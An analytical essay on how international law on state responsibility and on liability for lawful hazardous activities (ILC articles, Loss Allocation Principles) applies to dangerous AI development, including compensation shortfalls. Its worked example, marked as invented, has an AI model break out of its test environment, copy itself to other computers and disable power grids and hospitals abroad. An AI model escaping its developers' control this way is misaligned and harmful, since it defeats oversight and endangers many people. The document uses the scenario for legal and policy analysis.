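# Liability for lawful hazardous activities and responsibility for wrongful acts: the case of dangerous AI development

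## Two bodies of law: responsibility for wrongful acts and liability for lawful ones

The law of state responsibility determines what a state owes after it breaks an international rule. International liability, a younger and much less settled branch of international law, concerns harm from activities that no international rule forbids, such as running a nuclear power station or launching a satellite. It mainly addresses who bears the loss when such an activity injures people in another country. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to codify and develop international law, wrote the leading texts on both branches and deliberately kept them separate.

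The separation matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Suppose a government believes that a company in another state is building an AI system that could escape its developers' control and do serious damage abroad. It asks the other state to halt the work, and the other state refuses. If the refusal breaches an obligation, the government may in principle take a countermeasure by suspending one of its own obligations until the other state complies. For instance, it might freeze assets protected by a treaty. If the other state has breached nothing, the government can't take countermeasures. It can still protest, negotiate, withdraw favours, and seek compensation if the harm occurs, but compensation may be worth very little after harm on the scale it fears.

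### What makes an act wrongful

Under Article 2 of the ILC's 2001 articles on the responsibility of states (the Responsibility Articles), a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. Conduct is attributable to a state when international law treats it as the state's own, as it does with whatever ministries, courts and soldiers do in their official capacity. A private company's conduct is usually not attributable to the state, unless the company exercises governmental authority, acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Many AI developers are private companies, so a complaint would normally have to concern what the government did, or failed to do, about the company.

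A state can commit a wrongful act by failing to act. The International Law Commission's commentary gives two examples. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. In 1980 the court held Iran responsible for the "inaction" of its authorities over the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. Article 2 does not list fault or damage as elements of a wrongful act, so whether a state must have been careless or caused harm depends on the particular obligation.

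That last point rests on a distinction between primary rules, which set out what states must do, and secondary rules, which set out the consequences of a breach. Iran's duty to protect foreign diplomats was a primary rule, and its duties to end the breach and make reparation were secondary ones. The Responsibility Articles contain secondary rules almost exclusively, and the ILC wrote that it had not tried to define the obligations whose breach makes a state responsible. The articles therefore don't establish whether dangerous AI development is wrongful. An affected state, meaning one that suffers the harm or is exposed to the risk of it, has to find a primary rule elsewhere.

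The most likely candidate is a duty of due diligence, which requires the care expected of a good government but does not require a state to guarantee results. The care required rises with the danger. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes an example from deep-sea mining, where states sponsor private contractors to explore the international seabed. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsoring state is liable for damage done by its contractor only when the state's failure to meet its own obligations caused the damage. Those obligations include taking all necessary and appropriate measures to make the contractor comply.

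Countermeasures belong to the secondary rules because their purpose is to make a wrongdoing state comply. They are acts short of force that would be unlawful if they did not respond to an earlier wrongful act. In an arbitration between the United States and France over air services, the tribunal found that France had breached their agreement and that the American response met the legal requirements. A state that mistakes lawful conduct for a breach and takes countermeasures against it commits a wrongful act.

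Retorsion is the alternative that carries no such risk, because it consists of unfriendly acts that break no obligation. The ILC's examples include restricting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid. A government may stop giving a neighbour voluntary development aid for any reason or none. An embargo is less certain, since a trade agreement may forbid it.

### Why the Commission split the subject

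The ILC began work on state responsibility in 1955. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, did the most to shape the project as special rapporteur, the member who prepares drafts on a topic for the others. He wanted it to deal only with the consequences of breach. In 1970 he proposed to treat lawful activities such as spaceflight and nuclear power separately because "responsibility for risk" had an "entirely different basis", a phrase that later writers often quoted.

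If responsibility consists of what follows from a breach, it does not cover a state that has breached nothing, however much damage that state has done. Robert Rosenstock, whom Pemmaraju quotes, described the gap this left as acts that are not wrongful, that a state carries out with due care, and that still cause significant harm beyond its borders. A duty to pay for such harm has to rest on the creation of the danger. It brings no duty to stop or apologise, since the activity is lawful. The Commission accepted the separation and thought that studying the two subjects together would only make both harder to grasp.

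In a May 1973 debate at the International Law Commission (ILC), one concern among members was that people might take wrongful acts and risk for successive stages of one question if work on risk began only after work on wrongful acts had ended (ILC, 1973). That November, the UN General Assembly recommended a separate study of liability for the consequences of "other activities", according to *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* by the Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee. The ILC took up the topic in 1978 under a long title that referred to "international liability" for the harmful results of acts that international law does not prohibit.

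The title depended on the English distinction between "responsibility" and "liability". On one account, "responsibility" in common law refers to the consequences of unlawful acts, while "liability" can also refer to an obligation that a primary rule imposes. French has only *responsabilité* and Spanish only *responsabilidad*, so the names of the two subjects share a noun in two of the UN's official languages. Julio Barboza, a later rapporteur, dealt with this problem in his second report to the International Law Commission.

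Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur on the new topic, mainly wanted to help states build regimes that would regulate dangerous activities without prohibiting them. He called deciding who pays where no such regime existed "a secondary consideration, though still an important one". He also thought the topic could be useful where the rules on wrongfulness were still forming or were too complex to apply with confidence. Taylor, in *International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, interprets the project partly as an attempt to make up for the weaknesses of a system that depends on alleged breaches of "imprecise or disputed rules". AI is a fair example of a field where the rules are still imprecise or disputed.

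Quentin-Baxter's 1982 schematic outline combined duties to inform and to cooperate with a procedure for negotiating over losses. The one constant he found in state practice was that a state in whose territory a danger arises owes others "a duty to contain that danger". But under the outline, failure to take the required steps would not in itself give rise to any right of action. The ILC spent much of the following decade on this problem of duties without a legal remedy for breach.

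Barboza took over in 1985 after Quentin-Baxter's death and wrote twelve reports in twelve years. He deleted the clause that denied a right of action, but would have let an affected state seek redress only after a failure of care had caused actual harm. He first proposed that the state be strictly liable for compensation, meaning it would have to pay without proof of fault. Opponents objected that a state should not bear such a burden for lawful activities. By his reports of 1994 and 1996, Barboza had divided the burden between the state and the operator, the person in command or control of the activity. The state would answer for its own lack of due diligence, and the operator would pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault.

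Developing countries had a different objection. They had in mind the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, from a plant that the American company Union Carbide controlled. Pemmaraju describes their concern as one of knowledge and control, since a government may host a hazardous plant whose risks only the foreign parent company understands. In 1989 Barboza proposed to bind the state of origin, where the activity takes place, only if it knew or had means of knowing about the activity. He then revised the text to presume such knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. The same problem could arise for a government that hosts an AI laboratory whose work its officials cannot assess.

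By 1997 the topic had been on the ILC's agenda for nineteen years. A working group under Chusei Yamada recommended dividing it into prevention and liability, and finishing prevention first because that half was further along. Most states wanted the ILC to complete the liability half too, but a few, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic, preferred to abandon it. The ILC postponed the decision on liability and appointed Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao, the Pemmaraju of the 2023 account, as rapporteur. It adopted the articles on prevention in 2001, took up liability again in 2002, and finished in 2006 with principles on allocating loss.

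Ago had separated wrongful conduct from lawful conduct, whereas the ILC's 1997 division separated what a state must do before an accident from who pays after it. A state can breach a duty of prevention like any other obligation, so half of the topic that the ILC had created for lawful activities consisted of rules whose violation would be wrongful. Most of the later disagreement about what the separation means stems from this.

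### The three texts and their legal standing

None of the three texts is a treaty. The ILC sends its drafts to the General Assembly, which may call a conference to negotiate a convention, adopt the text as a declaration, or draw it to governments' attention. A draft that does not become a treaty is not binding in itself. It can still matter a great deal if it states customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

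The Responsibility Articles have by far the strongest position. Their 59 articles cover attribution, breach, excuses, reparation and countermeasures for every kind of international obligation. The Assembly took note of them on 12 December 2001 in resolution 56/83 (reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of relevant documents from the work of the International Law Commission*, 2006) but left open whether states would formally adopt them. States have not done so. At the most recent debate, in October and November 2025, several delegations wanted to negotiate a convention for legal certainty and equal participation, while others feared that negotiations would upset a careful balance. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, some of those opposed argued that the articles already largely reflect customary law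 and serve courts well as they stand.

Both sides in that debate saw value in the articles. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) ranked them among the Commission's most important achievements. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) was less enthusiastic but credited them with "useful guidance". The Sixth Committee then approved, without a vote, a draft resolution that acknowledged the growing number of court decisions referring to the articles and postponed the question of a convention until the Assembly's 83rd session, in 2028. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/159 on the subject on 15 December 2025, as the UN Sixth Committee's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly* shows.

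The nineteen Prevention Articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. They set out what states must do in advance to prevent or reduce that risk. The International Law Commission considered this part of the topic ready for a treaty and recommended one in 2001. In 2007, the General Assembly only commended the articles to governments, in resolution 62/68. They had not led to a convention by July 2015, according to the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*.

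Courts have done more than governments to support the Prevention Articles. Pemmaraju argues that the articles' principles are now customary law, because the ICJ and the law of the sea tribunal confirmed their main components in decisions of 2010, 2011 and 2015. But he is assessing his own work, and rulings that confirm particular duties, such as the duty to assess environmental impact, do not make all nineteen articles customary law. The judgments are still solid authority for the duties the courts applied.

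The eight Loss Allocation Principles apply after harm has occurred and recommend prompt and adequate compensation for victims, chiefly from the operator. The International Law Commission (2006) deliberately made them non-binding because it doubted that states could harmonise their national laws and expected principles to win wider acceptance than a treaty. It declined to say which parts, if any, reflected customary international law, and the principles do not affect claims for breach of the duty of prevention. The Commission asked the UN General Assembly to endorse the principles and urge states to carry them out, but the Assembly's resolution 61/36 of 4 December 2006, *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm*, only took note of them and commended them to governments.

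The UN General Assembly has considered prevention and loss allocation together since 2007. The latest resolution found for this report, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (resolution 77/106, 7 December 2022), commends both texts "once again" and invites further comments on what form they should take, including a possible convention on prevention. The Assembly will return to the item at its 82nd session, in 2027. Earlier resolutions came every three years, so the five-year gap suggests that governments see little urgency.

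An affected state that has only a claim to compensation therefore relies on the weakest of the three texts. The Responsibility Articles would give it a much stronger basis, but only if it can first identify a breach.

### Duties to pay for permitted conduct

In its general commentary to the Responsibility Articles, the International Law Commission (ILC) wrote that there "may be cases" in which states must compensate for the consequences of conduct that international law does not prohibit, or even expressly permits. Its example was expropriation, where a state may take foreign-owned property for a public purpose but must pay for it. The ILC wrote that such requirements "would involve primary obligations", so the state incurs responsibility only if it fails to pay. For the purposes of the articles, responsibility results "exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law".

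Suppose a lawful hazardous activity causes harm abroad. If a primary rule obliges the state to compensate for that harm, the state meets its obligation by paying and has done nothing wrong. If it refuses, the refusal is a wrongful act with all the usual consequences, and countermeasures become possible. Those countermeasures could lawfully aim to obtain the compensation, but not to end the activity, which remains permitted.

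The passage's cautious wording, "may be cases", does not establish a general duty to pay for transboundary harm. The International Law Commission surveyed existing schemes in 2006 and found that states had accepted state liability essentially only for activities in outer space; elsewhere, the operator is mainly liable. The Commission's own principles mostly set out what states "should" do about compensation. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so an affected state could not assume that a primary duty to compensate exists.

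The ILC put the words "not prohibited" into Article 1 of the Prevention Articles to separate liability from responsibility. The words define which activities the articles cover, but do not establish that any activity is lawful. According to the commentary, a state that invokes the articles against a neighbour's project may still argue later that the project is prohibited. A government could therefore ask for precautions over an AI programme without conceding that the programme is legal.

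Lawyers draw three different conclusions from this. On one view, dangerous AI development is lawful, and other states can expect only compensation. A second view accepts that the activity is lawful but treats a government's failure to control it as a wrong in itself. Critics such as Boyle (1990) doubt that the ILC should have separated the two subjects. Boyle called the liability topic "difficult and controversial" and asked in the paper's title whether the distinction is necessary. The three views differ on whether the state of origin can be in breach before any harm occurs, and on whether calling an activity lawful determines any of the duties that go with it.

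## The view that dangerous AI development is lawful and gives rise only to compensation

On the simplest reading of the ILC's texts, a state may host dangerous AI development just as it may host a nuclear power station. Its neighbours can ask for information and talks. If an accident injures people abroad, they should receive compensation, mostly from the company in charge. Until then nobody has committed a wrongful act, so nobody may take countermeasures.

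No writer on AI seems to have defended this position outright. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that human rights law obliges a state to address threats to life abroad that arise from AI development on its territory. But the ILC's texts are easily read as supporting the position, and a government whose companies lead in AI would have obvious reasons to adopt it.

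### No general treaty forbids the work

The argument starts from the absence of any general treaty obliging states to refrain from building dangerous AI or to stop companies from building it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* describes the existing standards, resolutions and summits as a "confounding patchwork" whose pieces are too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce. They do include a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose negotiation the European research project ENSURED (2025) has studied. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not ban building dangerous systems.

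Stronger agreements exist only as proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several, including a scheme for developers to coordinate pauses based on safety evaluations, a framework convention on global AI challenges, and a multinational consortium for advanced AI. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva in the summer of 2026 according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), does not oblige participating states to stop anything.

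Some uses of AI are still unlawful. A state that used a model to develop biological weapons, for example, would breach the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But the case at issue is a system built for ordinary commercial purposes that its makers turn out to be unable to control, and no treaty forbids states from allowing such systems.

The International Law Commission's texts on prevention and on loss allocation both cover only activities "not prohibited by international law". When the Commission discussed Rao's third report, it considered whether those words were still necessary, or even appropriate, in the Prevention Articles now that the subject was the management of risk. It kept them partly because of a concern, noted in its account of the discussion, that without them a failure of due diligence would make the activity itself prohibited. According to the commentary to the final text,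 a state's failure to meet its duties of prevention does not imply that the activity is prohibited.

Under this view, AI development remains permitted even if the host government's officials have neglected every precaution, which is a valuable concession to that government. A state that still wants to argue that dangerous AI development is prohibited has to find the prohibition in a rule other than the duty to take precautions.

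### The affected state has no veto

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), an affected state has many opportunities to object to a hazardous activity but no power to block it. If the state of origin assesses the activity and finds a risk of significant harm abroad, it must notify the states concerned and send them the technical information it has. Those states have up to six months to respond.

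An affected state that has not been notified can start the process itself under Article 11. It must supply a documented explanation of its concerns, and the ILC wanted more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the state of origin reconsiders and concludes in good faith that there is no such risk, it must give documented reasons and, if the other state is still dissatisfied, enter into consultations. During the consultations it must, on request, take feasible measures to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest the articles come to a power to halt an AI project, but the suspension is temporary and states can dispute when it is appropriate.

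Under Article 9, the two states consult to find acceptable preventive measures, based on an equitable balance of interests. Article 10 lists factors they should consider, none of which has a fixed weight. These include the degree of risk, the chances of preventing or repairing the harm, the activity's social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin, and the cost of doing the work elsewhere or by other means. Another is the standard of prevention that the affected state applies to comparable activities at home. This factor could embarrass a government that complains about a foreign AI laboratory while hosting a similar one.

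The talks must be genuine. The ILC relied here on the Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, where the tribunal held that consultations must not be "mere formalities". The tribunal also recognised that the objecting state might negotiate in bad faith to paralyse a project. Article 9(3) therefore allows the state of origin to go ahead if talks fail, provided that it still takes the other state's interests into account. The ILC reasoned that, without this permission, any state likely to suffer harm could in effect veto an activity by never agreeing to it.

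An earlier draft, the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability* (1996), was blunter. It said that after failed consultations the state of origin "may proceed with the activity at its own risk". The group, chaired by Barboza, thought that this permission "neatly separated" the topic from responsibility for wrongful acts. Harm could give rise to compensation while the acts that caused it remained lawful. The draft treated even a state's record on prevention as one of ten factors to consider when the two governments negotiated over payment, along with others such as how far each benefited from the activity.

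The ILC's 1996 draft is the Commission document closest to the view that dangerous activities are lawful but compensable. Its authority is limited because the ILC sent it to governments for comment without debating it in detail, and the 2001 articles omit the words "at its own risk". Both versions also preserve whatever other rights the objecting state has. Under Article 9(3) of the 2001 articles, a neighbour's refusal to agree cannot stop a project, but a state of origin that consults and then goes ahead has not necessarily met all its obligations.

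### Quentin-Baxter's clause and what its removal did

Earlier drafts gave this view a much firmer basis. Quentin-Baxter's schematic outline provided twice that failure to take any of the steps it required would "not in itself give rise to any right of action". As Pemmaraju recounts, unless the states agreed otherwise, the acting state kept only a loose continuing duty to review the activity, take whatever remedial measures it considered necessary and feasible, and pass on information as far as possible.

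Applied to AI, the clause would have let a government ignore a neighbour's warnings about a laboratory for years without giving the neighbour any legal claim. This followed from his aim of regulating dangerous activities without prohibiting them. He explained that the duty of care in his outline required a state to take account of other states' interests, but not to forbid whatever might injure them. He also did not think strict liability could be the scheme's only basis, because states did not agree that customary law imposed it.

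Other members of the Commission had doubts about procedures that a state could neglect without incurring any responsibility. Barboza (1985), in *Preliminary report on international liability for injurious consequences*, listed these doubts among the points he meant to re-examine. After criticism from inside and outside the Commission, he proposed deleting the clause.

The deletion removed an exception rather than creating a right of action. Under the ordinary rule, which therefore applies, a state that breaches an obligation commits a wrongful act even if no damage results, unless the particular obligation makes damage a condition. Barboza's own proposal did make damage a condition, because it would have allowed redress only where a failure of care had led to harm. An affected state would have had to wait for the accident before seeking redress, which is hardly better than the original clause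 for someone worried about a catastrophe.

The 2001 articles contain neither Quentin-Baxter's clause nor Barboza's condition. In the commentary, the ILC accepted that a state's failure of prevention could engage its responsibility even though the activity remained permitted. The claim that dangerous AI development is lawful therefore survives, but the claim that even a careless government owes only compensation has lost the only provision that supported it. Limiting what a government owes to compensation now depends on showing that it was not careless.

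### What the Loss Allocation Principles provide

If an affected state can expect only compensation, the terms of that compensation matter a lot. The International Law Commission explained its choices in the commentaries to its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), and the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) reproduces the eight principles.

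Principle 1 limits the ILC's 2006 text to transboundary damage from hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit. The damage must come through the activity's physical consequences, and the ILC assumed that the state of origin had met its duties of prevention. An activity qualifies if it has a high probability of causing significant harm or a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and the second description fits what people fear from advanced AI. The ILC declined to list specific activities because new technology would soon make any list out of date, so the absence of AI from the text is not evidence for or against its inclusion.

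Principle 2 defines damage as "significant" damage, meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. It includes death and injury, loss of property, harm to the environment, and the reasonable costs of restoration and emergency response. Lost earnings count when they result from injury or property damage.

Compensation is less certain for people who lose income without any such injury or damage. The ILC gave the example of hotels and fishing businesses that lose customers after an oil spill. Their claims had seldom succeeded, although some newer agreements allow them. The ILC thought it reasonable to expect efforts to compensate people who lost income directly through an incident. An AI system that shut down a country's payment network for a week might cause losses almost entirely of this kind.

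Environmental claims have had mixed results too. After the tanker Amoco Cadiz spilled oil off Brittany in 1978, a US court ordered the oil company Amoco to pay $85.2 million but dismissed the claim for ecological damage to sea life because nobody had standing to bring it. The ILC included environmental harm in its own definition partly to prevent such results.

The operator is the person in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs, and who that is depends on the facts. It can be a permit holder, or a parent company with actual control, but not an employee at the controls. A state that runs the activity itself can also be an operator, so a government with its own AI laboratory would pay compensation as an operator.

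The definition suits a reactor or a tanker better than an AI model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, while the American developer's is unsettled. The wording "at the time the incident … occurs" is harder still to apply to a system that has escaped from its developer, because perhaps nobody controls it at that time. A court could treat the escape itself as the relevant incident, or could rely on Principle 4, which allows liability to fall on another "person or entity" where appropriate, but neither answer is certain.

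Under Principle 3, the purposes are prompt and adequate compensation for victims and protection of the environment. The ILC traced the first purpose partly to the Trail Smelter arbitration and connected it with the idea that polluters should pay. It hoped that operators who had to pay for accidents would do more to prevent them.

Principle 4 contains the main scheme. States should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance, bonds or other financial guarantees. In appropriate cases, they should also require a national fund to which the whole industry contributes. If these measures are not enough, the state of origin should ensure that additional money is available. This last provision is the closest the Principles come to making the state pay, but it does not fix an amount, and the word "should" imposes no duty.

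The language is firmer on emergencies. Under Principle 5 the state of origin "shall" promptly notify the states that an incident affects or may affect, and "shall" ensure an appropriate response, which should rely on the best available science. The affected states must take all feasible measures to limit the damage they suffer. In a fast-moving AI incident, an early and honest warning might help other countries more than any later payment, since it would let them disconnect the systems at risk. Despite the word "shall", Principle 5 is non-binding, like the rest of the text.

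Under Principle 6, victims abroad should have access to the courts of the state of origin and to remedies at least as good as those that state's own residents receive after the same accident. They may also sue elsewhere, and they should have access to the information they need for their claims. Access to information could matter a good deal in a claim against an AI company, because most of the evidence of what its system did would be in the company's own records.

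Under Principle 7, states should conclude special agreements for particular kinds of hazardous activity, with industry or state funds to supplement what the operator can pay. Under Principle 8, each state should pass the necessary laws and apply them without discrimination by nationality or residence. Until states do so, victims have no enforceable rights under the Principles.

### Why the operator pays first

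The ILC placed primary liability on the operator partly because existing treaties did, with outer space as the main exception. Making governments pay for every industrial accident would have meant asking them to accept in a general text what they had refused in nearly every separate negotiation. Barboza had already met that resistance in the 1980s.

There were also substantive arguments for making the operator liable rather than the state. The operator runs the activity and profits from it, so it can usually do the most to prevent accidents and can include their cost in its prices. If the state pays instead, taxpayers subsidise a dangerous business and the business has less reason to be careful. Claims are also simpler for victims when there is one defendant and they don't have to prove negligence. That was the practical attraction of strict liability in the treaties on oil pollution and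 nuclear power, which direct claims to a single party.

The ILC wrote that the operator's primary liability "does not in any way absolve the State" from its own duties of prevention. It left open what share of the loss a state should bear, on the ground that a general text could not settle this for every activity. This is somewhat awkward for anyone who holds that compensation is the only consequence, because the ILC gave the state only a secondary role in the payment scheme on the understanding that it had separate duties, which this view tends to leave out.

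### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company in State A is testing an AI model when the model breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Over the next two weeks it disables power grids and hospital systems in States B and C. Thousands of people die, and the losses that qualify as damage under Principle 2 come to $400 billion.

State A has followed the Principles closely. Its law makes the company strictly liable with no upper limit. The company has $5 billion of insurance and can raise $60 billion by selling everything it owns. An industry fund holds $15 billion, and after the accident State A's parliament approves another $40 billion.

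| Source of money (invented figures) | Amount | Total paid | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's insurance | $5 billion | $5 billion | $395 billion |
| Company's assets | $60 billion | $65 billion | $335 billion |
| Industry fund | $15 billion | $80 billion | $320 billion |
| Grant from State A | $40 billion | $120 billion | $280 billion |

If the claimants share the money in proportion to their losses, each receives 30 percent of its loss. A family whose loss a court values at $1 million gets $300,000. It would get $200,000 without State A's grant, which no binding rule requires. The injured, their own insurers, and the governments of B and C bear the remaining $280 billion, and those governments have meanwhile paid for the emergency response. Businesses that lost only income may have no claim, and people who can't show that the model caused their loss may not have one either.

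These assumptions are generous. An AI company's value depends largely on what investors expect it to earn, and those expectations would probably collapse within days of such an accident, so assets valued at $60 billion might raise far less. State A could also have capped the company's liability. The ILC allowed such caps, and the schemes for oil tankers and nuclear plants include them. With a cap of $20 billion that included the insurance, the total available would fall to $75 billion, and the company would keep $45 billion of its assets. Victims would then receive less than 19 cents for each dollar of damage. Without a cap, if the accident had caused a further $100 billion of damage inside State A and those victims had an equal claim to the same money, everyone would receive 24 cents instead of 30.

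The shortfall also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, especially the worst ones, because the operator and its insurer bear none of the loss beyond what they can pay. If they can pay at most $65 billion, and an accident causing a $400 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $4 billion but their expected payment is $650 million, about a sixth of the harm. If the loss were $4 trillion, the expected harm would rise to $40 billion and their expected payment would still be $650 million, less than 2% of the harm.

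Past awards give little reason to expect compensation on this scale. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Compensation Commission approved $5.26 billion for environmental and public health claims, which one scholar cited by the ILC called the largest sum in the history of international environmental law. That amount would cover a little over 1% of the loss in the example. Iraq also owed it under the law of responsibility, for an unlawful invasion, so it is weak evidence of what victims of a lawful activity could expect.

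More money would solve only part of the problem. Payment cannot compensate the dead, and a disaster that destroyed governments, courts and insurers would leave no one to bring a claim or hear it. The ILC recognised a milder form of this difficulty in 2001, when it preferred prevention partly because compensation "often cannot restore the situation" that existed before the accident.

None of this proves that dangerous AI development is prohibited, because a poor remedy does not make lawful conduct unlawful. But the ILC's case for letting hazardous activities continue depended on society keeping the benefits while innocent victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. If nobody could pay that compensation, the second condition fails. A defender of the view must argue either that such extreme harm is too improbable to govern the general rule, or that states can build a much larger compensation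 system.

### Proposals for AI and the law in force

Tran's January 2026 paper is the fullest recent attempt to work out what such a system might look like. It draws on the treatment of vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage, and takes from them strict liability, the channelling of claims to a designated party, pooled compensation funds and the sharing of risk among many contributors.

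One of Tran's main models is the no-fault schemes that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. Victims could receive payment without proving that a manufacturer had been careless, even in countries with weak courts or insurance markets. The other main model is nuclear power. In the 1950s, private companies in the United States hesitated to build reactors because the damage from an accident could exceed what they or their insurers could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance, which Tran puts at $50–65 million. Insurers shared that risk among themselves, and the federal government provided coverage for larger losses.

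Tran does not think either scheme can simply be applied to AI. Governments backed vaccines because the public urgently needed them, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. If states guarantee the losses, the companies keep the gains while the public carries the risk. Such guarantees could also encourage countries to compete by regulating less. Tran finds public money easier to justify where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. The paper proposes no particular institution, because rivalry between states makes a binding agreement unlikely for now.

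Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that responsibility for harm from AI can be harder to trace. Tran classes a reactor accident as a risk of relatively low complexity, however terrible, since investigators know which plant failed and who ran it. An AI system may have a developer in one country, a firm that adapted it in a second and a user in a third. Extra layers of insurance help cover a large loss but don't identify who should pay for it. In the example above, a new international fund of $100 billion would still leave $180 billion unpaid.

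Other proposals stay within national law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. This is very close to what governments should do under Principle 4. A state that enacted the bill and opened its courts to foreign victims on equal terms would put part of the Principles into effect without a treaty.

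Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary accompanying the bill, argues that a single failure could do damage that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". That is a good reason to move the cost to the developer, who chose to take the risk. It is a weaker reason to expect full payment, because the developer's assets are also limited, and an insurer that cannot absorb the loss cannot cover the developer for it either.

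The European Union has the nearest thing to binding law. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the EU's AI Act and its revised Product Liability Directive with a British statement on liability for AI harms. The British statement is an expert account of existing law and creates no new rights. The AI Act mainly regulates risk in advance. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, but as Tran notes, the EU never adopted it.

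The remaining instrument, the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, whether or not they were at fault, and it eases the burden of proof for claimants in technically complex cases. In these respects it does what Principle 4 recommends. But victims still have to establish a defect, businesses cannot claim under it, and it requires neither insurance nor an industry fund. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, and the company in the example could rely on this defence because its model escaped during testing.

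## The view that the activity is lawful but failing to control it is wrongful

The International Law Commission's account of how prevention relates to responsibility places greater demands on governments than the compensation view does. Under paragraph 6 of the commentary to Article 1 in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the activity remains permitted when a state neglects prevention, but "State responsibility could be engaged to implement the obligations". A country may lawfully host a chemical plant, for example, and still act wrongfully by never inspecting it. The same would apply to an AI laboratory if the rules on hazardous activities cover AI at all.

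This distinction affects what the state must do after a breach. It would have to end an activity that international law prohibited, but if it has only breached a duty of prevention, it must do what it neglected, and the activity can usually continue once it has. A government that let a laboratory operate without any assessment of the danger would have to order one, tell its neighbours the results and impose suitable precautions. It would have to close the laboratory only if nothing less amounted to proper care.

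### Why "lawful but compensable" describes only a careful state

The International Law Commission repeated this position in 2006 in its commentary to the Loss Allocation Principles, and wrote in the Principles' preamble that states "are responsible for infringements of their obligations of prevention". It designed the compensation scheme for damage that occurs even though the state's duties of due diligence "have been fulfilled". Such damage might occur, for instance, because the required precautions proved inadequate or because nobody could have identified the particular risk when the state authorised the activity.

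"Lawful but compensable" therefore applies where a state took due care but harm occurred anyway. If the state was careless, its legal position depends on which duty it neglected. Procedural duties require steps such as assessing a risk and notifying neighbours, while the substantive duty requires adequate measures against the risk itself.

| Conduct of the state of origin | No harm abroad | Significant harm abroad |
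|---|---|---|
| It took due care | No wrongful act and nothing to pay | No wrongful act; the operator should compensate victims |
| It neglected a procedural duty | Wrongful act | Wrongful act; the state also owes reparation for harm that its neglect caused |
| It took inadequate precautions | Lawyers disagree | Wrongful act; the state also owes reparation for harm that its neglect caused |

The hypothetical accident described earlier left victims $280 billion short, although State A had made every financial arrangement that the Principles recommend. If State A had also supervised the company with due care, no general rule would oblige it to cover the shortfall. If it had let the company test the model without assessing the danger, States B and C could claim reparation from State A for the loss its neglect had caused. Causation would be hard to prove, because State A would probably argue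 that the model would have escaped even after a proper assessment. States B and C would also need evidence that State A had been careless, whereas victims claiming against an operator under strict liability don't need to show that the operator was careless.

### The duties in the Prevention Articles

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) reproduces the nineteen articles, which fill only a few pages, but omits the ILC's commentary, which contains most of the detail.

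Under the duty of due diligence in Article 3, the state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk of it. According to the International Law Commission, the state needs a legal system and enough resources to monitor hazardous activities, and it must write accepted international standards into its national law. It must also keep up with science and technology, because a precaution that was reasonable ten years ago may not be reasonable now.

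The ILC drew on the Alabama arbitration, which concerned British-built warships that served the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain seemed to overlook a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government that hosts an AI company could not excuse itself by saying its own law gave officials no power to intervene.

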